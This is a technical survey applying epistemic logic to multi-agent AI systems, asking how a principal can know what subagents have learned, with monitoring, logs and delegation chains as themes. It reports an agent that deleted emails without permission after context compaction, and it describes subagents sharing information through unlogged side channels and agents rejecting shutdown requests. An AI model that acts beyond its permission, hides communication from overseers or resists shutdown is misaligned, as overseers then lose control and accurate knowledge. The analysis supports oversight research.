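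Galimullin and Kuijer suggest that agents might avoid the limits of language by merging their databases or neural networks. Giving an agent the complete contexts of s and t is probably closer to this than giving it a summary from each. The intersection sets an upper limit on what m could learn from any exchange of messages between s and t. If m receives only summaries, it may know less than this, because summaries can leave things out and agents can miss inferences. Baltag and Smets noted in 2021 that the order of messages can also matter, because one announcement can make other information impossible to express.

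Messages can also inform whoever overhears them. In an example from Baltag and Smets's 2026 paper, Alice has the number 2 and Bob has 3. Both know that the numbers are consecutive and that neither is negative, but each sees only their own. If Alice openly hacks Bob's database, she learns his number, while an onlooker learns only that she now knows it. Suppose instead that someone repeatedly asks them whether they know each other's number, and they answer truthfully, publicly and at the same time:

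- In the first round both say no, so neither has 0, because anyone with 0 would know that the other has 1.
- In the second round both say no again, so neither has 1.
- In the third round Alice says yes and Bob says no, so Alice has 2 and Bob has 3.

Anyone who heard the answers and knows the rules now knows both numbers, though nobody has stated either. A compliance officer who reads the subagents' messages could learn inside information in the same way. A reliable record of which subagent had access to which store would show whether m knows the two facts, without revealing the facts themselves.

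### Which pooling is permissible?

A principal may want to forbid a merger rather than just track it. *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (Dong, 2024) describes a company with two servers. One links users to their IDs, and the other links those IDs to the websites the users visit. In the example, data protection law lets the company sell a customer access to either server but not to both, because together they reveal which websites each user visits.

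Dong represents such rules by marking some links between worlds as permitted. An agent may share its knowledge if the recipient still has at least one permitted link afterwards, which means that it remains uncertain in an approved way. After one server shares its knowledge, the customer still has such a link. The other server's knowledge would remove it, so the second disclosure is forbidden, whichever server goes first. (The symbolic definition is looser than this. It asks only whether the recipient considers possible some world that has a permitted link, even if the link is another agent's, and would therefore allow both disclosures.)

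For the bank, the permitted links could be those between worlds that differ in exactly one of the two facts. An agent with one answer has such a link at every world, and an agent with both answers has none. The principal can therefore know that the merger is forbidden without knowing whether either fact is true.

Applying the rule is harder, because whether a transfer is permissible depends on what the recipient already knows. A principal that judges each transfer separately would allow both. Even a principal that checks what the recipient knows can approve a forbidden transfer if it missed an earlier one. If m has secretly received the answer about the price, a principal that believes m knows nothing will approve sending it the answer about the regulator.

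## Ending a subagent

Removing a subagent s from the model deletes all its links, which leaves no worlds that s considers possible. Whether s knows q depends on such worlds, so it is unclear what "s knows q" means once s has ended. Researchers in distributed computing faced the same problem with processes that crash, and the literature now contains three answers. The bank calculations below do not come from that literature.

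### What an ended subagent knows

All three answers come from work on geometric models called simplicial complexes. Each corner stands for one agent's state of information. Joined corners make a world, so a line is a world with two agents and a triangle is a world with three. If two worlds share a corner, the agent at that corner cannot tell them apart.

Suppose the principal p does not know whether the parent agent a has ended the subagent s. A triangle with corners p, a and s represents the world in which s still exists. A line from the same p corner to a new a corner represents the world in which s has ended. The triangle and the line share only p's corner, so p cannot tell which world is actual. The parent agent can, and so can s while it exists. Suppose also that q is true in both worlds and that s knows q in the triangle. Does p know that s knows q?

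*A Simplicial Model for KB4_n* (Goubault, Ledent and Rajsbaum, 2021) keeps the ordinary truth clause. An agent without links then knows everything, including contradictions, which is how the paper defines a dead agent. Living agents know only truths. In the example, Kₛq is true in the triangle because s knows q, and true in the line because s is dead there, so p knows that s knows q. The paper proves this equivalent to "p knows that if s is alive, s knows q".

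In *Wanted Dead or Alive*, van Ditmarsch and Kuznets (2021) treat statements about a dead agent's knowledge as undefined, because a dead agent can neither know something nor be ignorant of it. A living agent knows φ if, among the worlds it considers possible, φ is defined in at least one and true wherever it is defined. By this rule too, p knows that s knows q, because Kₛq is true in the triangle and undefined in the line. They read such knowledge as "as far as I know" and warn that it is unstable. If p finds out that s has ended, only the line remains, and "p knows that s knows q" becomes undefined. In their logic, true positive formulas do not always stay true after an update.

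*Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators* criticises both answers. It finds it absurd that a dead agent should know a contradiction, and it finds the rules for what is defined complicated. In its own language, anyone who mentions what s knows must first choose between "if s exists, then" and "s exists and". This gives two versions of the claim about p:

| Claim | p is unsure whether s has ended | p knows that s has ended |
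|---|---|---|
| p knows that s knows q, for Goubault and colleagues | True | True |
| p knows that s knows q, for van Ditmarsch and Kuznets | True | Undefined |
| p knows that if s exists, s knows q | True | True |
| p knows that s exists and knows q | False | False |

Only the last version prevents p from counting an ended subagent as one that knows q. The unnoticed copy required the same fix, which was to test whether s "exists and knows whether q". With the existence condition added, the ordinary truth clause causes no problem, because "s knows q" can be read as short for "if s exists, s knows q".

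The addition also affects what knowledge p can lose. In the logic of Goubault and colleagues, "s exists" means that s does not know a contradiction. "s exists and knows whether q" therefore contains a negated knowledge claim, so it is not a positive formula, and ending s makes it false.

Adding existence to the question works less well if statements about dead agents are undefined. *Bisimulation for Impure Simplicial Complexes* (Bílková, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2024) shows that the original language of that logic cannot express that an agent may be dead. The paper adds a statement "s is alive" for each agent, which is always defined. But "s is alive and s knows q" is still undefined in the line, because "s knows q" is undefined there. The combined statement is true in the triangle, the only world where it is defined. So p knows that s is alive and knows q, but p does not know that s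 is alive.

*Impure Simplicial Complexes* (Randrianomentsoa, van Ditmarsch and Kuznets, 2022) gives a related example, in which an agent is unsure which of two others has crashed. It knows a fact about each, but not their conjunction, because the two facts are never both defined in the same world. A principal that knew that either s or t had ended, but not which, could be in this position. The calculations below therefore use the ordinary truth clause, with explicit checks for existence.

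### What the survivors know together

In the suspected reading, s has read the file, but p, a and t cannot tell whether it has, so each of them links all eight pairs. The principal wants to know whether s knows whether q.

While s exists, the four agents could answer this by pooling their information. The intersection of their relations links the actual pair, (w₁, yes), only to itself and to (w₂, yes). They therefore have distributed knowledge that q is true and that s knows it.

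Now a ends s while everyone watches. This event is possible at every pair, so all eight remain, but s no longer has any links. The intersection of the relations of the remaining agents, p, a and t, links all eight pairs. s had read the file in only four of them. Even if p, a and t pool everything they know, they cannot tell whether s had read the file or whether q is true.

Ending s also removes the distinction from the model itself. Before the ending, (w₁, yes) and (w₁, idle) differed only in what s knew. Afterwards the same facts are true at both, and each survivor considers the same pairs possible at both, so no formula about facts and present knowledge is true at one and false at the other. Four worlds are therefore enough to describe the situation. Apart from the absence of s, they are the four worlds from the start of the example, before anyone had read anything. Goubault and colleagues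 describe a similar case, in which a process that crashes before sending any message leaves things as if it had never existed.

A simplicial complex could not represent this loss. Each survivor has only one state of information, so their three corners make only one triangle, and q cannot be both true and false in one triangle. In such models, everything that is true is distributed knowledge among the living agents, a restriction that ordinary epistemic models do not have. Goubault and colleagues adopt as an axiom the extreme case, in which a sole survivor knows everything that is true. A principal that outlived all its agents would then know whether a price had been agreed. A modeller could avoid this by adding the takeover target and the regulator as agents that know q and r, or by allowing several copies of the same triangle, as van Ditmarsch and Kuznets suggest for a similar difficulty.

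The outcome is different if s tells t whether q before s ends. Only a subagent that has read the file can do this, so a principal that sees the message being sent, but not its contents, can rule out the four *idle* pairs. After s has ended, t knows whether q in all four remaining pairs, so the principal is informed about t.

If the principal cannot rule out a message, or does not notice one, the model has twelve pairs, eight without a message and four with one.

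| What happened before s ended | Does a survivor know whether q? | Result of the test for t |
|---|---|---|
| s told nobody, and p believes this | No | Informed |
| s told t, and p saw it | Yes, t does | Informed |
| s told t, and p only suspects it | Yes, t does | Uninformed |
| s told t, and p noticed nothing | Yes, t does | Misled |

In the first and last rows, the principal considers the same eight possibilities. If it had ordered that subagent s be ended to keep the information from spreading, it would believe in both cases that this had worked.

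The survivor that holds the information may not know that the agent it came from has ended. Goubault and colleagues describe three processes that start with the values 1, 2 and 3 and send them to each other. The second process may crash after its message reaches the first but before it sends one to the third. The first process then knows that the second had the value 2, but it cannot tell whether the second has crashed.

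### An ending that the principal does not notice

Singh and colleagues model an ending that some agents do not notice with another example from their dormitory. John, a resident, leaves, and only the warden, the guard and the people in one hall see him go. In the agent-update frame, the departure has a removing link for John, and the links of the residents who did not see him leave lead from it to an event in which nothing happens. Those residents still believe that John is there, and that the warden, the guard and the people in the hall believe this too.

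Suppose s reads the file while the principal watches, and the parent agent then ends s without the principal noticing. Each of the four pairs after the reading can be followed by the ending or by nothing, which gives eight pairs. The principal's links lead only to the four in which nothing followed, and in all of these s exists and knows whether q. At the actual pair s does not exist, so the principal is misled about "s exists and knows whether q". The original test, which checks only Kwₛq, would again return "informed".

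The principal also keeps forming new beliefs about s. Suppose a now sends the regulator's decision to every running subagent, and p sees the message being sent but not what the decision is. In every situation p considers possible, s now has both answers. The principal may then try to keep s away from the trading desk, although no such subagent exists.

This mistake is less dangerous than missing a copy, because the principal overestimates how many agents hold the information. But the principal may put off questioning s, thinking it can do so later, and by then there may be no surviving agent that can answer.

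If the parent agent announces that s has ended, it removes every situation that the principal considers possible, as with other misled principals. The announcement works if the principal merely suspected an ending. (Neither Goubault and colleagues nor van Ditmarsch and Kuznets could model John's departure, because in their models a living agent always considers the actual world possible.)

A principal could detect a subagent's ending soon after it happens by requiring a message from each subagent at fixed intervals. This resembles the systems with timed rounds that Goubault and colleagues distinguish from systems without a common clock. In each timed round, every process sends a message, and if one is missing at the end of the round, the others know that its sender has crashed. Without a common clock, nobody can tell a crashed process from a slow one. For the principal's check to work, the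 parent agent must not be able to send the messages on a subagent's behalf.

### Did the subagent know when it acted?

An auditor usually asks about the past. The US insider-trading rule described earlier concerns what a trader was aware of when it traded, and by the time anyone asks, the subagent that traded may have ended. Compare two sequences:

- s reads the file, trades, and ends.
- s trades, reads the file, and ends.

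In the first sequence but not the second, s knew whether q when it traded. After either sequence, s has no links and the facts about the takeover are the same. The language used so far can describe what agents know now and what they would know after further events, but it has no formula for what s knew earlier. So the logic could not express what the principal has learned about the trade, even if the principal watched every step.

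*Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* (2014) adds a "yesterday" operator, where [Y]φ means that φ was true one step ago. Both epistemic models and action models get extra arrows that connect each moment to the one before it. An action model can also include an event that is always possible and that every agent links only to itself. The product of the old model with this event is an exact copy of the old model, so the earlier situation remains available after the update, and the subagent s still has its links in the copy.

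The formula [Y][Y]Kwₛq, which uses two such operators, distinguishes the two sequences. Two steps before the end of the first, s had read the file and was about to trade, so the formula is true. Two steps before the end of the second, s had just traded and had not yet read the file, so the formula is false. To choose the right number of operators, the auditor has to know how many steps ago the trade happened.

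The auditor can use the operator to state the question, but no one learns the answer from it. After the suspected reading and the ending of s, [Y]Kwₛq is true at four of the eight pairs and false at the other four. A formula can again distinguish (w₁, yes) from (w₁, idle), but the principal still cannot tell any of the eight pairs apart.

However, a principal that knew the answer at the time can keep it. With perfect recall, if the principal knows φ before an event, it knows afterwards that φ was true one step ago. This holds for any formula φ, including one about what an agent does not know. For example, a principal that knows that s does not know whether q may no longer know this after the next event, but it will still know that s did not know when s traded. The bank should therefore date its findings about what a decision-maker did not know.

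A stored record achieves something similar without a new operator. In an action model that can change facts, reading the file can make a new fact h true, "s has read the file". Fact h stays true after s ends, just as Goubault and colleagues let facts about a process's starting value stay true after the process crashes. *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators* objects that such facts make sense only if they describe what an agent did before it died, but h meets this condition. The record must also include the order of events to settle whether s knew at the time it traded.

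After the suspected reading, h is true at four of the eight pairs. If the principal reads a reliable record of h, the update removes the other four. The principal then knows that s had read the file, but still doesn't know whether a price has been agreed. If only the parent agent can read the record, whether s had read the file is distributed knowledge among the surviving agents, and the principal depends on the parent agent's report to learn it.

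A record of file readings is not enough if s could have learned q in another way. For example, if s were a full copy of a parent agent that had read the file, s would know whether q without opening the file, so h would stay false. Answering the auditor in such cases also requires a record of what the parent agent handed over when it created s and of every message s received afterwards.

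## What current agent software lets a parent agent and a principal see

So far the modeller has decided what the principal p can tell apart. In a working system, this depends on what the software passes on and stores, and on who opens the records. The product facts below come from 2026 papers and from documentation that changes every few weeks, but the matching patterns of links and the results for the takeover example do not.

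The parent agent *a* usually gets little more than a final report from each subagent. By default the principal gets only *a*'s account of those reports, but it may be able to open stored transcripts of everything the subagents did.

### How a subagent starts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can create a subagent in two ways, which resemble the short brief and the full copy. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context, without the conversation so far or the files the parent has read. A *fork* inherits the whole conversation up to its creation.

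A subagent's fresh context still contains a task message from the parent agent and, for most subagents, the project's standing instruction files. If somebody at the bank had noted the agreed price in one of those files, nearly every new subagent would start with it, whatever the parent wrote in the task message.

The brief can also contain a lot of information. *SearchSwarm* reports that subagents given only a bare instruction tend to search aimlessly or repeat earlier work, so it requires the parent agent to explain why the task matters, what the investigation has established and what remains uncertain. This is sensible for research, but a parent agent that had established the takeover price might well pass it to a subagent that didn't need it.

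A parent can give a subagent access to information that is no longer in the parent's own context. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a system that stores every message word for word but replaces older ones in the main agent's context with summaries. Only subagents may expand a summary into the original text. If the summary omits the price, the parent could give subagent s a reference to the stored message, and s could look up the price. The earlier rule that a parent cannot pass on a distinction it cannot draw still holds for the creation of s, but the modeller has to add the lookup as a separate event.

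The principal may not know whether a subagent started as a fork. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked the product's behaviour against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026 and reports that Claude can now start forks on its own by default. A user who asks for an independent check of a draft may therefore get one from a fork, which has a copy of the conversation that produced the draft. If a has read the price, and p sees a new subagent but cannot tell whether it is a fork, p does not know whether the subagent knows the price.

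A permission rule can forbid forks, so that p no longer has to consider a full copy possible. It still has to find out what was in the brief. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives the user more control over whether subagents exist at all: according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, it creates them only on explicit request. (The examples there use GPT-5.4, so the documentation may lag behind the product.)

### What comes back

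In Claude Code, only a subagent's final message returns to the parent, and Anthropic states that this is true of forks too. A parent can receive even less in *Quine* (Ke, 2026), which runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process. The process must report an exit status, a number from 0 to 255, but need not produce any other output.

Suppose s reads the price file while working on another question and does not mention the file in its final message. If a considers such a reading possible, its links follow the pattern of the suspected reading, and it is uninformed. If a assumes that s looked only at what its task required, it is misled. *SearchSwarm* requires subagents to cite a source for every important conclusion, which lets the parent check those conclusions. A citation of the price file would reveal that s had used it, but a missing citation is only weak evidence that s had not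 read it, because s cites sources only for what it reports.

If the final message does mention the price, the parent learns it, and the principal depends on the parent to pass it on. Codex waits for all the requested results and then gives the user one consolidated response. A parent that receives q from s and r from t has both facts, so it has become the merged agent. Neither subagent has inside information, but the parent does, and a principal that checked only the subagents would miss this.

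The principal can often see much more than the parent. Claude Code keeps a separate transcript file for each subagent, and the user can open a running subagent's transcript and send messages to the subagent. Codex lets the user switch between active agents and inspect their work. But the transcript files are on the user's machine, so a bank's compliance department would need access to that machine to read them.

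A principal that reads the full transcript can find out whether s read the price, but it will probably also learn the price. For a compliance officer, this is a drawback that the seen reading did not have.

### Messages between subagents

Claude Code's subagents can message each other if the parent has named them. Agents normally coordinate by direct message in agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that each team member has its own context and mailbox, and that any member can write to any other without going through the lead, which is the parent agent. Once a user has enabled the feature, Claude may form a team without being asked and without requesting confirmation.

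So s could tell t the price without agent a learning of it. Each mailbox is a file in the team's folder, and the software deletes that folder when the session ends. The message should survive in s's transcript, because agents send messages by calling a tool and transcripts include tool calls. A principal that wants to reconstruct the exchange should therefore keep the transcripts.

A side channel with no record is worse. Two subagents with access to the same computer could exchange notes through a temporary file that nobody logs. A principal that knows this could happen is uninformed about what t knows. A principal that believes every message between subagents goes through the mailboxes is misled.

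Names can also mislead an observer. Codex can show many instances of the same agent under friendlier, display-only nicknames. In Claude Code, a new agent can reuse an earlier agent's name. Claude Code now refuses to deliver a message if the name has moved to a different agent during the conversation, but a person reading an old log has no such protection and could credit one subagent with what another learned.

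### What remains when a subagent ends

In the model, ending s removes all its links, but ending a subagent in real software is often less final. When a Claude Code subagent completes its task, the parent can usually revive it by sending it a message, and it continues with its full history, including earlier tool calls, results and reasoning. This also works if the parent stopped the subagent, but if the user stopped it, the user must resume it first. Two built-in types, Explore and Plan, cannot be resumed.

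The modeller therefore has to choose whether a completed subagent still "exists". Since one message can bring it back with everything it knew, the bank should count it as existing for as long as that remains possible.

In an agent team, the lead can send another agent a shutdown request, which that agent may reject with an explanation. A principal that sees the request but not the answer cannot tell whether the agent is still running. An agent's absence from the display doesn't show that it has ended either, because once every agent has finished its current work, the software hides idle ones after 30 seconds, although they are still running and can still receive messages.

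By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. This removes both a copy of the information and the best evidence of what s knew when it acted. An auditor who asked about a trade two months later would find no transcript unless the bank had set a longer retention period.

A Claude Code subagent can have a memory folder that persists across conversations. When a subagent of the same type starts, the software puts the beginning of the folder's index file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into its context. If s writes the price there before it ends, its successor t starts with the price in its context. In the previous section, s could pass on its knowledge only by telling a subagent that already existed. With a memory folder, s can also pass it on to a subagent created later.

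In Quine, an agent's context disappears when its process exits, but its files remain. An agent can also restart itself with an empty context and keep the same process number. Someone watching the process list would not see an agent end, even though the restarted agent knows only what its predecessor saved or passed on.

The table gives the result for the principal in each arrangement. In every row, some running subagent does know whether q.

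| What the principal has to go on | What it considers possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A final report that does not mention the price | A reading or none | Uninformed |
| A stored transcript that nobody has opened | A reading or none | Uninformed |
| A full transcript that it has read | Only what happened | Informed, but also learns the answer |
| A side channel that it knows of but cannot inspect | A message or none | Uninformed |
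| A side channel that it does not know of | No message | Misled |
| Notes from an ended subagent, which it has not read | Notes with or without the price | Uninformed |
| Notes from an ended subagent, which it does not know of | No notes | Misled |

If the parent agent sees only final reports, it cannot rely on stored transcripts in the same way. It is then uninformed in all seven cases, provided it considers the reading, message or notes possible.

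### Can a log show what a subagent learned?

A log of actions is easier to search than a transcript, and it need not reveal file contents. But ordinary logs often leave out which job an action belonged to. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) studies this problem for *delegations*, which are lasting authorisations that a user or service gives to an agent. It proves that if a log records events, their attributes and their causal connections, but nothing about delegations, more than one assignment of events to delegations fits the log.

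The proof assumes that any two different ways of dividing the events between two delegations would produce the same log, so nobody can work out the right division from the log alone. In an example from Mishra and Sharad that illustrates this, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a message there and writes a report. Grouping these five events by time gives one job, grouping them by tool gives two, and grouping them by technical trace gives five. The six-event example they give first does not illustrate the point, because the two divisions it compares are identical.

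Several possible worlds are consistent with the log, and the principal cannot tell which one is actual. Suppose the parent agent runs one job for the bank's trading desk and another for its research department under the same account, and the log shows that somebody read the price file. The principal then knows that a subagent in one of the two jobs read it, but not which job, so it cannot tell whether the trading desk is affected.

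Mishra and Sharad's solution is a gateway between the agents and their tools. It adds several things to the record of each tool call:

- an identifier for the delegation, tied to an authenticated user or service
- the identity of the agent
- the resource and a standard verb, such as "read", "write" or "share"

When one delegation leads to another, as when an agent creates a subagent, the record links the two. An investigator can then look up everything that happened under a delegation and its descendants. If an event has no known delegation, the gateway marks the delegation as unknown, so that missing information isn't mistaken for the absence of a delegation. The gateway stores neither prompts nor the contents of files. This helps the bank because the log can reproduce the seen reading, in which p learns that s read the price file but not what the file contains.

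To measure how badly other methods do, Mishra and Sharad generated artificial activity for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. One method grouped events by trace. In two of the three kinds of work tested, it recovered a median of only 6% and 4% of a delegation's events. Grouping by time recovered all of a delegation's events at the median, but left many groupings possible. When agents created other agents, the median was 10,856 possible groupings. (The paper's text attributes this figure to the trace method, but its table of results gives it to the time method.)

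The gateway's own perfect scores follow from its design, as Mishra and Sharad acknowledge, and apply only to events that pass through it. The experiment therefore shows how the other methods fail under conditions its designers chose, not how often companies lose track of real agents. The gateway appears to add little overhead. In a small test with real tool calls, it added 247 bytes to each record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

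Even a complete record of tool calls would not show what a subagent learned. Mishra and Sharad claim only to attribute actions, not reasoning or intentions. An entry showing that s read the price file is good evidence that s knows whether a price has been agreed, if the principal knows what the file contained at the time. That can be hard to establish later. For example, Ehrlich and Blackman's system stores only the location of a large file, so if somebody edits the file, the record no longer shows what s saw.

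A missing entry in a log of actions is much weaker evidence of ignorance than an entry is of knowledge. As the previous section noted, a record of file readings leaves out what s received from its parent or in messages. In Claude Code, it would also leave out anything the software had loaded into the subagent's context from a memory folder or project file. To show that a subagent does not know something, the bank needs a record of everything that entered the subagent's context, including these files.

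Official guidance has begun to recommend keeping parts of such a record. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing agent risks, including traceable identity, auditability and legibility. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, recommends making it easier for users to connect a final output to the agent work that produced it.

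### Monitoring through a chain

A subagent may delegate to subagents of its own. Soldani reports that Claude Code allows three levels of subagents by default, and only the top-level subagent's summary reaches the main conversation. The user can still inspect the lower subagents, because the software shows the whole tree and all of them belong to the same session.

Such access may be impossible when the agents belong to different organisations. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers an agent A that delegates a task to B, which delegates part of it to C. A may have no agreement with C entitling it to monitor C's work. B may withhold its supplier's identity from its client, and the agents may use different monitoring systems or have different duties of confidentiality.

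They propose that B monitor C, write a summary of C's performance, sign it cryptographically and send it to A. In effect, A monitors how well B monitors C. A has to trust B's ability to monitor C, which a third party could certify.

If A is the principal, B the parent agent and C the subagent s, this is again the truthful report from the parent agent, and it helps only if it covers what the principal needs to know. Tomašev and colleagues give an example report that contains notice that a subtask is complete, a quality score and the computing time used. A bank acting as principal could receive thousands of honest reports like this without learning what the subagent knows. To find out, it would have to require the parent agent to report whether the subagent had seen the price.

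A signature shows who wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, but B can still sign a mistaken report. If C delegates to another agent D, B knows about D only what C reports, so C and B must both observe correctly and pass on what they observed. The earlier conditions for learning from silence, that the agent can look and must report, then apply to both of them.

Confidentiality can also limit what a principal sees. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service could replace raw logs with attestations that use pseudonyms. The principal might then learn that some subagent had read the price, but not which one.

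They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. A subagent could in principle prove that it had computed its answer from approved files alone. But the proof would cover only how the answer was computed, so the subagent might still have read the price file without using it.

### Who reads the records?

A principal learns from a stored record only if somebody reads it, or if something reliable reads it on the principal's behalf. The volume of records makes this difficult. According to Soldani, Claude Code runs up to 20 subagents at once by default and can use as many as a thousand in a single run. In Mishra and Sharad's small test with real tool calls, 150 runs produced about 70,000 events, about 470 per run.

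Soldani concludes that one person can no longer supervise the software "by attention alone", though this is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *span of control* from research on human organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. They consider it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and expect the number to depend on the task. Data & Society recommends that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

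Better records may not be enough if the evidence in them becomes less useful. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) for the UK AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts and a review of the literature on five sources of evidence about AI systems: their behaviour, written reasoning, internal activity, memory and training for honesty. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. A principal that relies on transcripts may then learn less from them about what a subagent has worked out.

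Companies already use AI models to review agent activity that people cannot read themselves. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, summarises OpenAI's March 2026 description of how it monitors its internal coding agents. A model reviewed each session, including the agents' reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside the system. People saw only the sessions that the model flagged as problematic.

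For the principal, such a monitor resembles a parent agent with a duty to report. If the monitor flags nothing, the principal can draw a conclusion only about what the monitor checks for. Reading the price file with permission is not misbehaviour, so the absence of a flag from a misbehaviour monitor leaves the principal uninformed about whether subagent s knows the price. The bank could instead have a model read each subagent's transcript and report whether the subagent has learned if a price has been agreed. A reliable "yes" or "no" would make the principal informed about what the subagent knows without revealing whether a price has been agreed.

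## How language-model agents differ from ideal knowers

A complete record of a subagent's context shows what information reached it. An action model derives what the subagent knows from that information by assuming that every agent knows all the consequences of what it knows, never forgets, and takes in each event exactly as it happened. Language-model agents and the people who oversee them break all three assumptions. The applications to the takeover example below do not come from the literature.

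### Missed consequences

Under the truth clause for knowledge, an agent that knows φ also knows everything that follows from φ, because whatever follows from φ is true in every world where φ is true. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Hintikka with first identifying it, and adds that such agents know every tautology.

Encryption shows how strong it is to assume that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. In a public-key system such as RSA, the private key follows mathematically from the public one. An ideal knower with the public key and an encrypted file stating the takeover price would therefore know the price. A real subagent could not calculate the private key if it was long enough.

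*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tested whether language models draw such consequences, using 1,400 puzzles like the muddy children puzzle. In each, the language model plays one of ten agents and has to work out a fact about itself from what it sees and what the others have answered so far. A program that eliminates possible worlds supplied the correct answers.

Gabay and colleagues varied the story and the structure of their puzzles to separate reasoning from recall. Three of the seven stories are classics, and four are new, including one about gymnasts who wonder whether they have reached a final. In half the puzzles, each agent sees everyone except itself, as in the classic versions, while in the other half each agent sees a random selection of the others.

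Gabay and colleagues found that most of the language models they analysed solved puzzles with the classic structure, even when the story was new. Accuracy fell sharply for all the models when the puzzles used random selections. The researchers conclude that the models had relied on a familiar pattern, but puzzles with random selections are also harder, which could explain part of the drop. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had no tools, so current models probably do better.

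For the bank, this means a subagent may have the answers to "q or r?" and "if r, then q?" and still not work out q. A strong model is unlikely to miss this if the two answers are side by side, but it might if they are far apart in a long context.

### Forgetting

When a context nears its size limit, the software usually replaces it with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary omits does not reach the language model in later steps. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a summary made in the middle of a search that omitted four facts the agent had already verified, leaving the agent to guess.

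In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in stronger agents. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or deriving its version from the original. These three rules appeared once, at the start. The average number of rules omitted rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth, because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, although the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints.

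The task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the software compacted their contexts earlier. A principal therefore cannot reliably tell from the quality of an agent's work whether the agent has forgotten something.

Forgetting can also change what an agent does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The compaction summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Based on the published figures, the agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost.

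These two experiments counted rules, not facts such as a price. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped about 6% of instructions on what to build, but over a third of those on how to work or what to leave alone. Summaries seem to keep what the agent needs to continue, so a price that s needed for its task would probably survive, while one it came across by chance might not.

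An agent may also recover a price it has forgotten. In one method that Salle and colleagues tested, the software saved the old context to a file that the agent could reopen. The bank should not treat s as ignorant of the price while s can open such a file.

### Events taken in wrongly

If a later event corrects earlier information, an ideal knower uses the correction. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested whether subagents do so when they inherit an outdated conclusion. In one task, a subagent sees a list of purchases and must name the category with the highest spending. Its parent's old note gives groceries as the answer, which was true until more restaurant bills arrived. A newer note gives dining, which the purchases confirm. Some subagents received only the purchases, some also received the newer note, and some received both notes, with up to 32 copies of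 the old one.

With 32 copies, the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 66% to about 47%. Models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters were 13 to 20 percentage points more accurate than with the purchases alone, because they used the newer note and ignored the old one. The accuracy of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did not change. The "danger band" is the range of sizes between the smallest model and these larger ones, where a model is accurate enough to get worse but still relies on the old note.

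Without the newer note, however, the larger models were no safer. All four that Hu and Ramachandran tested this way followed the old note in 69% to 97% of cases, even though the purchases gave the right answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%.

These models are tiny by current standards and mostly ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a strong subagent would perform. *STALE* (2026) tests a related ability, whether agents notice that a new observation implicitly invalidates an older memory. Hu and Ramachandran report that the best model scored 55.2% on its 400 scenarios.

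The form of a message can also affect how a language model responds, whereas in a product update, two messages that rule out the same worlds have the same effect. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared language models that had seen a series of outcomes with others that had read a summary of it. In models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, a summary of 64 observations could carry up to five times the weight of the observations when new evidence arrived. The difference largely disappeared if the model first wrote the counts into its context. So if the takeover collapses, a subagent that was told "a price has been agreed" may respond differently from one that read the minutes of the meeting, even though both gave the same answer before.

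### Acting on what others know

When a principal relies on a parent agent's reports, the parent has to track what its subagents know and what the principal doesn't. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models match people on many tests of reasoning about others' beliefs, but that small changes to a test's format can disrupt their performance.

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in *EnactToM* whether models also act on such beliefs. In 300 tasks, agents move around a simulated home with private information, limited messages and rooms they may not enter. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when each had all the information, so that later failures would come from how agents shared it. They scored whether the home ended up in the right state, and separately asked each agent what another agent knew.

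None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts. Gemini-Pro completed 6.7% of single attempts at the hard tasks but passed the belief questions in 63.3%. This gap is partly due to selection, because the program that wrote the hard tasks worked mainly from examples that earlier models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of attempts but passed the belief questions in only 27.5%. A model can therefore fail a task despite correctly stating what others know, or complete a task without stating it correctly.

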